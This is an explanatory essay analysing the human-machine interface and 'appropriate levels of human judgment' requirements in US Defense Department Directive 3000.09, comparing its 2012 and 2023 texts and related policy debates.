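# Human-machine interface requirements in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

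## What Directive 3000.09 is and why it speaks of interfaces

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", sets the department's policy on weapons that find and attack targets partly or wholly on their own. The department (which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It covers these weapons from design and testing to use in combat, and names the officials who must approve some of them.

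A small part of the directive concerns the human-machine interface, meaning the screens, alarms, switches and procedures through which operators learn what a weapon is doing and give it commands. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. More broadly, the directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

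As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but no new version had become public by early December.

### What a directive is

A DoD directive is internal policy. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense signs it, and it assigns duties to the parts of the Department.

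A directive needs no vote or public comment, and a later Secretary or Deputy Secretary can replace it by signing a new one. Only Congress can pass or repeal a statute. An agency makes a federal regulation under powers that a statute gives it, normally after publishing a draft and taking public comments, and the final rule can bind people and companies outside the government.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) opens with a list of the bodies it applies to: the Secretary's office, the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the defense agencies and every other organization within the Department. Manufacturers are not on the list, so the directive affects a company that builds a missile indirectly, when a military service writes the requirements into a contract or specification. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry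 in a database of AI governance documents, classes the directive as applying mainly to government, not the private sector. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text. His line-by-line annotation of the new version, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), describes it as essentially guidance to "internal DoD components" on what they have to do.

The directive is not optional inside the Department. But the officials who apply it work for the same organization that wants the weapon.

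### The 2012 text and the 2023 reissue

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 on November 21, 2012. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, says the United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons. His 2022 commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, is also a useful short guide to how people misread the directive.

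The stated purposes of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) are to set policy and assign responsibilities, and to provide guidelines that minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". These are, roughly, attacks on people or things the weapon's users did not mean to attack. The guidelines address safety, and the document does not discuss whether a machine should ever kill a person. A 2017 amendment changed only organizational titles and references.

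Kathleen Hicks, Deputy Secretary of Defense under President Biden, approved the reissue of January 25, 2023. The reasons were partly administrative. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, cited the Department's rule that directives must be reissued within certain periods, as well as changes in its structure and in the world. Breaking Defense, a defense news outlet, published a description of the new text as "not a major policy change", and Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive* (2023) relayed a report that the core was unchanged.

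Most of the revisions clarify the directive. Scharre explained that the 2012 text outlined a review process for certain weapons but did not make clear where a program should go to start it, or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it. The 2023 text names an office to receive requests, creates a working group to give advice, and adds a flowchart. It also defines "fielding" (making a weapon available for operational use, as distinct from tests, exercises and experiments), which the first version left undefined. The sentence about appropriate levels of human judgment did not change. Scharre thought changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around that phrase.

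A few of the edits did more than clarify the policy, though. In 2012 the Department required that testing, training and doctrine "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated; in 2023 it required "sufficient confidence", which Scharre called a softer requirement. Another edit tightened the policy by adding that a weapon must complete its engagements within a geographic area, as well as a timeframe, consistent with what its commander and operator intend.

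The edit that matters most for interfaces widened an exemption from review by senior officials. The 2012 text exempted certain defensive weapons if they protected a manned base or vehicle on site. The 2023 text also exempts such weapons when they defend a base from a distance or defend uncrewed vehicles, so the operator may be somewhere else. Scharre pointed out that people had physical control under the old rule and could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. A remote operator has to rely on the interface and its communications link.

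### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Harpy, a drone made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a clear example, and CSIS notes that the manufacturer openly calls it an autonomous weapon. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles a region for up to nine hours. When it detects radio emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, it homes in on the source and attacks without anyone approving that particular target.

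An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system whose operator can intervene and end engagements before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon has failed. Scharre gives Aegis, the combat system on US Navy ships, as an example. In its most automatic setting, Aegis can fire on incoming missiles without a further command, while the crew watches and can stop the engagement.

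A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may still track objects, point out possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot, and steer itself in the last seconds. The directive also places "fire and forget" homing munitions in this category. The AIM-120 AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, is one example. A pilot selects an enemy aircraft and fires, and near the end of the flight the missile's own radar switches on and finds the target. If another aircraft is in the airspace the radar searches, the missile may home in on that one instead. Such a munition counts as semi-autonomous because crews must follow firing procedures that maximize the chance that it will find only the selected target.

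The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select targets without an operator, but it defines a semi-autonomous weapon by people's intention to use it only against targets they have selected. The distinction therefore depends partly on plans and training, and an engineer cannot always tell the two apart by inspecting the hardware.

The 2023 text narrows the gap at one point. A "specific target group" now means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. A weapon sent to destroy any tank of that model it finds is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose the model. Scharre considered this the most significant clarification in the document.

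The definitions do not mention artificial intelligence or autonomy in flying or navigating, though people often associate both with autonomous weapons. Conventional software can be enough for a high degree of autonomy, as Allen observed in discussing the Harpy. Flying or navigating autonomously does not place a weapon in the category if a human still selects the target.

Many weapons, including Aegis and the Army's Patriot air and missile defense system, also have several modes. The 2023 text makes explicit that a weapon with any autonomous mode counts as autonomous when the Department decides whether top officials must review it. For the operator, though, the category can change with a switch setting, so it is important that the display makes the current setting obvious.

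People still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the term to the software that fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once.

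The directive's interface clauses apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so the distinction between the two matters less for interfaces than the limits of the directive's scope. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and, in the 2023 text, any system that is not a weapon system. Targeting software in a command post could be excluded on that last ground, and the interface clauses would then not apply to its screens. Bondar and Mande's proposal would bring such software under the directive.

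### No ban, and no "human in the loop"

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack before it happens. Many people, including some senior officers, mistakenly believe that it does one or the other.

Allen collected two examples of the mistake. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorize the engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a lethal effect against another human required a human in the decision-making process, and that this was well within current policy. Allen replied that no such requirement exists in the directive or in any other Department policy, and that the phrase "human in the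 loop" never appears there. The Department had expressly waived its special review for defense against incoming drones, among other uses, so Pelini, an officer in charge of requirements, thought that policy forbade something it allowed.

The directive sets out a procedure. Some autonomous weapons need senior review, meaning approval by three top officials before formal development and again before fielding. Others are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against missiles and other objects. Murray's version of the belief is closer to the text than Pelini's, because no exemption covers autonomous weapons that select people as targets. But the directive only requires senior review for those weapons and does not prohibit them.

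The mistake probably comes from the human judgment clause, which sounds as if it requires a person to approve each attack. But a commander can also exercise judgment earlier, when deciding whether to launch a weapon, where and for how long. Because the policy allows this, the interface clauses are harder to apply than they would be under a human-in-the-loop rule. If an operator had to approve every attack, an interface would have one obvious purpose, to show each target well enough for the operator to approve or reject it. Under the actual policy, the same brief clauses have to cover an AMRAAM pilot, an Aegis crew watching a series of automatic engagements, and the people who launched a Harpy some hours ago.

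### Why a weapons policy covers interfaces

The directive speaks of interfaces because its glossary counts "faulty human-machine interaction" as a possible cause of failure. The glossary defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss or degradation of what a system should be able to do, or the system's inability to perform as intended or designed. Other possible causes include human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and cyberattacks. The first version of the directive also listed "human-machine interaction failures".

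The 2023 text defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 definition covered only force that resulted in damage and considered only what operators intended. Under the 2023 definition, firing at the wrong aircraft is an unintended engagement even if the shot misses.

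Given these definitions and the directive's stated purpose, the interface is a safety component, like a fuse or a radio link. An operator may believe that a weapon is waiting for permission when it is free to fire. If the weapon then shoots down a friendly aircraft, under the Department's definitions this is a failure that led to an unintended engagement, even if all the software ran as written. Better guidance code would not have prevented it. The danger was familiar by 2012, because Patriot batteries had shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

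The interface clauses also state their own purpose, which is to enable operators to make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets. This ties them to the human judgment clause, because a person who cannot tell what a weapon is about to do has little basis for judgment.

A sentence added to the directive in 2023 explains that minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not avoiding all risk by never engaging. Scharre read this as an acknowledgment that nobody expects zero failures. The directive does not give a figure for an acceptable level or define "readily understandable", "clear" or "appropriate".

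Do the directive's few sentences on interfaces and human judgment regulate the design of weapons, or do they only state an aim? To regulate design, they must exclude some designs. An engineer must be able to compare a proposed console with them and find that it falls short, and an official must then be able to refuse the weapon. An aim may be sincere and widely shared without excluding any console.

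## Reading the interface clauses of 2012 and 2023

The directive repeats the same three interface clauses in three places, so an engineer checking a console against it has only a few lines to work from. The policy section describes what the interface must be like. The list of responsibilities requires the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of the defense agencies to design interfaces that fit that description. The checklist for senior review requires top officials to confirm that the interfaces fit it before fielding.

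These statements appear in the 2012 directive in paragraph 4.a.(3), Enclosure 4 item 8.a.(4) and Enclosure 3 item 1.b.(5). In the 2023 version, their numbers are 1.2.a.(3), 2.9.b.(6) and 4.1.d.(5). A neighboring paragraph, 4.a.(2) in 2012 and 1.2.a.(2) in 2023, also calls for "appropriate" interfaces and controls, along with protection against tampering and cyberattack.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
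|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets" | "informed and appropriate decisions regarding the engagement of targets" |
| Verb | The interface "shall" | The interface "will" |
| Understanding | "readily understandable to trained operators" | The same words, plus an example: "clearly indicating what actions operators need to perform" and which ones the system will perform |
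| Status | "traceable feedback on system status" | "transparent feedback on system status" |
| Switching | "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions" | The same words |
| Technology | No equivalent | Technologies and data sources "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" |
| Testing, training and doctrine | "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | "will provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
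| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select and engage new targets | No equivalent |
| Systems that are not weapons | No mention | Outside the directive |

The repeated statements are not quite identical. In 2023, the example about operator and system actions appears only in the policy section. The list of responsibilities refers back to that section, but the checklist for top officials does not. In both versions, the checklist is also broader because it requires the "system design" as well as the interface to be readily understandable, so a clear interface would not be enough if the weapon's behavior confused its operators.

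The neighboring paragraph ties its requirements to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a weapon that can do little harm may face weaker ones. The interface clauses apply in full regardless of potential harm, both to a device that only jams enemy radar and to a missile that can sink a ship.

### "Traceable" and "transparent" feedback

The directive defines neither "traceable" nor "transparent". In engineering, something is usually traceable if a person can follow it back to its source. Traceable feedback therefore suggests a record that lets someone find out, after an alarm, which sensor reading or software state set it off. Transparent feedback suggests something the operator can see and understand at the time.

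A console could meet the 2012 requirement for "traceable" feedback but fail the 2023 requirement for "transparent" feedback, or the reverse. For example, a launcher that logs every change of mode but shows the current mode only in a submenu gives feedback that is traceable but hardly transparent. One that shows the mode in large letters but keeps no log has the opposite problem. On this reading, "transparent" suits the clause better, because an operator deciding about a target needs the status now, while a log mostly helps investigators.

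The change may also be purely editorial. In 2020 the Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is called "Traceable". It concerns how well personnel understand an AI capability, including its development and data sources. By 2023 the word therefore had an official meaning that fits poorly with feedback on a screen. Scharre annotated only the most significant changes and did not comment on the interface paragraph.

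The new clause on technology restores some of what "traceable" may have covered. It requires appropriate technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre connects this addition with deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, because deep neural networks are often opaque and hard to explain. But the clause also applies to systems without AI, so conventional targeting software has to be auditable too. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), a defense official says that not all autonomous weapons would use AI.

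The technology clause does not give operators a right to an explanation. The directive does not specify who the "relevant personnel" are; they may include operators, or they may be test engineers or accident investigators. The clause may therefore allow a recognition program that its developers can explain in detail but that shows the operator only a box around a vehicle. An evaluator who objected to the program would have to rely on the interface clauses and show that trained operators do not readily understand the box.

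### The example of an understandable interface

The 2023 example is the most concrete part of the interface clauses. It suggests that an interface can be made understandable by showing what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, an academic comparison of the two texts, quotes Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review. He said that every change to the directive responded to at least one question about the old version, so the example was presumably added because someone had asked what "readily understandable" meant.

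The example addresses a well-known kind of accident, the mode error, in which an operator does something that would be right in another mode of the system but is wrong in the current one. With a weapon like Aegis, a sailor can hold fire by leaving the controls alone when the system needs a command to fire, but doing the same in its most automatic setting allows it to fire. A display that marks the next action as the sailor's or the system's shows the crew which situation they are in and gives them some warning of what the system will do.

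The example is optional because "such as" introduces it. A designer may make the interface understandable in some other way, and an evaluator cannot reject a console only because it lacks this kind of indication. But an evaluator who finds that trained operators cannot tell who will fire next can now cite the directive's example.

*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* argues that another edit, replacing "human operator" with "operator" in the definitions, is dangerous because it opens the way for software to act as the operator. The 2023 glossary calls an operator a "person", and in American law a person can be a corporation, which might make its decisions through AI. If that were right, an interface could count as "readily understandable" even if only a program could understand it.

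The argument is weak for the interface clauses. The 2012 versions also used "trained operators", without "human", and the 2012 glossary already defined an operator as a person. The services must also certify that operators have been trained in how to exercise human judgment over the use of force, a requirement that makes little sense for software. Commenting on the definition, Scharre writes that there is no need to worry about "bots controlling bots".

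### Whether the duties became weaker

The Department's drafting rules suggest that the interface duties did not lose force when "shall" became "will". Under the Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards* (2012), which took effect that June, policy writers use "must" and "will" instead of "shall" for required actions, to keep the language plain. The 2012 directive, issued five months later, followed this rule only in part, using "shall" for interfaces and "will" for testing a few lines apart.

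The later *DoD Issuance Style Guide* (2025) keeps the same approach. "Must" marks a mandatory action, "will" marks a required action in the future, and "may" or "can" marks an optional one. Writers are not to use "shall." Saying that an interface "will" be readily understandable therefore creates as much of an obligation as saying that it "shall" be.

The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" softened the requirement for what testing, training and doctrine must together achieve: weapons that function as anticipated, keep engagements within set limits and are robust against failure. That requirement concerns interfaces only indirectly, because faulty human-machine interaction is one of the listed causes of failure. The interface clauses themselves did not soften. They require the interface to be readily understandable, and sufficient confidence that it is would only be a way of judging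 whether that requirement is met.

The softer wording is also closer to what testing can show. If a weapon goes through 300 independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate under those conditions is below about 1 percent. More trials lower that figure but never bring it to zero. The Department did not say how much confidence is sufficient. It also kept the old verb in the section on testing, where the stated purpose of tests is still "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The softer standard probably governs, because the policy section states the duty and the testing section only introduces its procedures.

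### What the clauses leave open

The interface must provide feedback on *system status*, a term the directive does not define. The closest entry in the Department of Defense glossary is "operating state", a variable or set of variables that reflects the status of the system. The directive requires evaluators to examine how the weapon behaves in a new operating state, but not to check that the display shows that state. An engineer could sensibly test the display by using the glossary definition to list the weapon's states, such as standby, searching, tracking and free to fire, and checking that the display distinguishes all of them.

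Read literally, the status clause does not require an interface to show the status of an individual engagement. A console could comply by correctly showing that the weapon is in automatic mode and that all sensors are working, even if the operator does not know which of six aircraft the weapon is about to attack, whether a missile has left the launcher, or how many seconds remain to call off the attack.

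One argument against the literal reading is the stated purpose of the clauses, which is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. A second argument applies only to operator-supervised weapons. By definition, their operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and they can hardly do so if they don't know that it has begun. An evaluator who wants engagement information on the screen therefore has a strong case for supervised weapons, but has to rely on the stated purpose alone for other weapons.

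The clause on switching requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, but it does not list the functions or require that anyone be able to turn the weapon off after launch. A missile that nobody can recall could comply if the procedures before launch are clear. For weapons that use AI, the 2023 text adds the Department's principle that AI must be "Governable", which goes further by calling for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behavior.

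The directive sets no numerical requirements for interfaces, such as a maximum time for an alarm to appear or for an operator's command to take effect, or a limit on how many steps a shutdown may take. It also sets no standard for symbols, colors or layout. The 2023 text cites Military Standard 882E, on system safety, for the design of hardware and software. This is the only military standard among the fifteen documents in its reference list, and the 2012 list had none. Neither list includes a standard for human engineering, the discipline of fitting equipment to the people who use it, although the Department has one, Military Standard 1472.

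The directive cites no human engineering standard, although a citation would take only one line and the Department's style guide tells writers to cite other documents instead of copying from them. A military service can still put such a standard into a contract, but the directive does not require it to.

The 2023 text makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the formulation of "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. Switches, alarms and screen layouts are mostly non-AI elements, so the directive leaves the concrete requirements for a console to later work.

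### The lost-communications rule

The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones, to be designed for failed or degraded communications. In those conditions, the weapon was not to autonomously select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. An evaluator could test this by having an operator select one target, jamming the link, putting a second target in the weapon's path and seeing which one it attacked.

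The 2012 rule did not prohibit a weapon from attacking an already selected target after it lost its connection to the operator. Tan writes that early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small munition that circles before it strikes, could pursue a selected target after losing the connection.

The 2023 text has no such rule, and Scharre's notes do not mention its removal. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what people intend the weapon to attack, now covers part of what the rule covered. If a company designs a drone to choose new targets when the link fails, the drone has an autonomous mode and needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The 2012 rule seems to have had a similar effect. It was one of the conditions for ordinary approval, and a weapon that did not meet those conditions needed approval from top officials, so neither version bans such a design outright.

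The difference between the 2012 and 2023 versions matters when a weapon selects its own target though nobody intended it to. Suppose a drone loses its link and, because of a flaw in its recognition software, switches from the tank its operator selected to a nearby truck. Under the current definition, the drone is still semi-autonomous because its makers intended it to attack only the tank. The flaw would have violated a specific design rule in the 2012 directive. Now an evaluator has to rely on the general duty to minimize failures, whose listed causes include communications degradation.

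Another edit partly offsets this. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended, the 2012 version required it to stop or "seek" more operator input before continuing, while the 2023 version requires it to stop or "obtain" that input. A drone without a link can send a request and get no answer, so under the new wording it must stop. But this applies only when the drone cannot keep to its limits, and in the example the truck may well be inside the permitted area and the attack within the permitted time.

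How a weapon behaves without a link to its operator has become more important since 2012. Bondar and Mande of CSIS call this link the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems, because most become useless when jamming or terrain cuts it. Designers therefore have a strong reason to let a weapon keep operating without it.

It can also be unclear whether an operator has already selected a target. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance found it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. An operator with a working link could look at the pictures and decide, but if there is no link, the answer depends on how the designers programmed the swarm.

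Operators cannot rely on the interface if the link to the weapon fails, so they need to know before launch what the weapon will do in that case. The 2023 example mentions actions the system will perform, which could cover this, but only if the designer chooses to read it that way.

### Which interfaces the directive covers

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, but their interfaces must meet the same three requirements as those of autonomous weapons. The requirements therefore apply to the display a pilot uses to fire an AMRAAM.

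The directive's exclusions leave some odd gaps in what the interface clauses cover. The directive does not apply to munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire, even though that operator may depend on a sight or screen until impact. It also excludes unguided munitions, mines, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Scharre's example of an unarmed platform is a surveillance drone. An officer may pick a target from the drone's video, but the interface clauses do not govern the drone's controls. The 2012 exclusion covered unarmed platforms only if they were unmanned, and the 2023 text extends it to those with a crew.

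The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but it relies on the "current edition" of the Department's dictionary of military terms to define "weapon system". A change to the dictionary could therefore alter the directive's scope without a new directive. The definition long printed there includes the related equipment a weapon needs to be self-sufficient. That would cover a missile battery's console, but it does not make clear whether software that serves many weapons from a headquarters is also covered.

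### Software that recommends targets

The interface clauses cover targeting software that is part of a weapon, because pointing out and ranking targets are among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may have. For example, if a missile battery's own computer points out an incoming aircraft to its crew, the crew's display has to be readily understandable and show the system's status.

A separate program that does the same work at a headquarters is probably outside the directive. Bondar and Mande discuss the Maven Smart System, software built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, meaning an established acquisition program. Suppose software of this kind proposes a target, an officer approves it, and a missile unit elsewhere carries out the strike. The directive covers the missile, but it probably does not require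 the software's designers to show the officer which steps the program has already taken or whether one of its data feeds has failed.

A small change in the glossary makes the boundary less clear. Target selection was defined in 2012 as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, but in 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement. An officer who approves a strike makes the determination, but software that puts a building on a list of proposed strikes has arguably identified it for engagement. Even so, a program that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon system, because such a system must also be able to engage them.

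In a proposal from CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that the directive defines autonomy by what a system does, so it should not matter whether the decision to strike comes from a drone or from the software that commands it. They would change the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They say the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to death or destruction.

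Software that can order a strike by itself meets both of those descriptions, but software that recommends a target and waits for an officer meets only the broader one, because a human still has to intervene. Taken literally, the proposed definition would not bring recommendation software under the interface clauses unless the Department also classed it as semi-autonomous.

Much of the current concern is about software that recommends targets. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions involving AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). AI has a growing role in identifying and recommending targets, and it leaves people less time to intervene. What the approving officer sees, and for how long, depends on the design of the interface.

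The broader version of the CSIS proposal would cover this software, but it would also cover many other programs that can contribute to a strike, such as those that sort satellite photographs or schedule tanker aircraft. Tan agrees that it is unclear where the directive places AI that proposes courses of action to commanders, but wants clearer categories rather than a wholesale rewrite. An even smaller amendment would be enough for interfaces. The Department could apply the three clauses to any software that recommends targets, whether or not it counts as a weapon. The approving officer would then be as entitled to an understandable display as a missile crew is, and planning software would not have to go through senior review.

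## Deciding what "appropriate levels of human judgment" asks of a design

An evaluator can compare a console directly with the interface clauses, even if people may disagree about words such as "clear". The human judgment clause is harder to apply because the appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and how commanders plan to use it. The directive contains no scale of levels, but the US government has explained how it interprets "appropriate levels of human judgment", mainly in talks with other governments.

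### How the government reads the phrase

The fullest explanation of "appropriate" is in the US working paper *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), written for talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper describes the term as flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain of warfare, the operation and even the function within one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is better. The paper's examples are the missile-defense systems Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, which can hit a projectile much faster and more accurately than a gunner aiming by hand.

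Ramos (2026), a critic of autonomous weapons, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that weapons which choose their own targets may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where enemies hide among civilians. While leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorized fire on the wrong location after snipers, a machine-gun team and radio intercepts had all pointed to the same conclusion, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, a suggestion that concerns interfaces as much as autonomy.

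People can also exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. In the US delegation's 2016 opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier gave this as the reason for the American wording. The statement says the relationship between human and machine extends through development and use, and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, explains judgment as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require manual control of it. The Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), published a month later, says that a person must assess the conditions in which the weapon will operate and decide to deploy it, after which it may act on its own.

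NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, quotes a Department official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when using autonomous capabilities. The Congressional Research Service had just written that the clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean this. The two statements agree only if "the loop" includes the decision to switch a weapon on. A designer who took the official literally would build a screen for approving every attack. The directive does not require such a screen, and a Phalanx crew would have no time to use it.

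The clause requires weapons to *allow* people to exercise judgment, which is less than ensuring that they do. Meier (2015), in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, used the stronger word, telling other governments that the directive's extra requirements were there to "ensure" appropriate levels of judgment. Michael Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, was more careful in an interview for Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said the directive is about the process for developing and fielding these weapons, while the law of war and separate policy on the use of force govern whether a human takes a substantive part in the decision.

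The directive tells users to act with appropriate care, but a design can satisfy the human judgment clause even if a careless crew later misuses the system. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether a competent, trained crew would have the information, time and means to judge.

### Judgment and control

The US government distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control over the weapon. In the 2018 paper, it gives the example of an operator who has meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon but exercises little or no judgment, because he only presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes something similar in Gaza, where Israeli operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target generated by a system called Lavender. At that pace, one person could approve 180 targets an hour with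 a working approval button but hardly any judgment.

Automation can also leave more room for judgment, because an operator freed from basic tasks has more time to understand the wider situation. The paper cites the Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into the ground and then hands control back. The pilot briefly loses control but gets the result he or she wanted. The example illustrates the distinction well, but it is a fairly easy case. Engineers can program the pilot's intention years in advance because pilots almost always want to avoid the ground, whereas the decision to attack a particular truck depends on facts that may change within the hour.

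Many other governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2018) noted that some states had added words such as "meaningful" or "effective" to emphasize that control should not be illusory. The word "meaningful" is there to exclude an operator who presses the button by reflex, so that example is a good objection only to a rule that requires control without such a qualifier.

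The 2018 paper also objects that control systems vary so much that discussing one weapon may teach little about the next, and that the law of war has never included general standards for them. The United States sees control as a useful means of protecting civilians that should not become an end in itself. The disagreement continued at the March 2026 session, where, the Lieber Institute reports, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful human control or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The United States refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". That wording would give an engineer even less guidance than "appropriate levels", because good faith is a quality of the person using the weapon and cannot be supplied by a screen.

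"Meaningful human control" has no settled meaning either. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, observes that for some people it implies a hand on the trigger, while for others it could include an engineer who programs part of the targeting before the battle. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, identifies three main kinds of control: over the weapon's parameters, over the environment where it is used, and through human-machine interaction during use. An American official could describe the first two as judgment that people exercise in advance.

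The strict version of meaningful human control, in which a person decides on every attack, would require a screen that shows each target early enough for the operator to refuse it and a stop button that works almost until impact. Because the button needs a communications link, a munition that searches for targets under jamming would fail the rule however good its planning screen was. The looser version counts limits in the code as control, so the equipment could be much the same as under the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment."

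The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires a screen that informs whatever decision people make. If they decide only whether to launch, a planning screen that nobody looks at again may be enough. A stop button that works after launch is not always necessary. The Lieber Institute takes the standard to mean that commanders and operators must be able to intervene and override functions when necessary, but this goes beyond the directive's text, whose definitions include that ability only for operator-supervised weapons.

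A working stop button does little good if nobody thinks to press it. Holland Michel warns against "a kill-switch that you'll never touch" and recommends interfaces that make people think before they approve an attack, for example by requiring them to check other sources for civilians near the target. The human judgment clause would support such a feature on a weapon whose operator approves each target, but the interface clauses probably would not, because a button that approves a strike with one press is already understandable.

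### Whether training can make up for a poor interface

The interface is only one of the things that can allow human judgment over a weapon. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, the Department of Defense requires top officials to verify before fielding that the system's capabilities, interfaces, doctrine, training, and tactics, techniques and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment. Doctrine is general guidance on how forces fight, while tactics, techniques and procedures are the detailed methods a crew follows. The officials consider these elements together, so a strength in one can offset a weakness in another.

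The same checklist has a separate item that repeats the interface clauses, and another that requires adequate training. The better reading is that the Department can trade interface quality against training and procedures under the human judgment clause, but must still meet the interface clauses. Officials have to verify every item on the list, and the interface item would have no effect if training could always replace it. A program manager might argue that these items only serve the broader goal, so a weapon that allows good judgment by other means has met them in substance. The interface clauses give this argument some support because they begin by stating their purpose, which is to let operators make informed decisions.

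How much this limits the trade depends on the defect. For example, a ship's console might mark the free-to-fire state only with a small green square in one corner, and the program office might prefer not to redesign it.

It could add a week of training. The clause on understanding concerns "trained operators", so training is part of the standard. Sailors may learn to read the square at a glance, but if they still hesitate or confuse it with another symbol after the course, the display is not *readily* understandable. The clause on status does not mention training, and training could not supply an indication of the free-to-fire state if the console had none.

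The office could also write a procedure in which a second sailor reads the mode aloud every minute. This would help the crew exercise judgment, and it would count in favor of the weapon under the human judgment clause. But the square would be no clearer, and the second sailor could misread it too.

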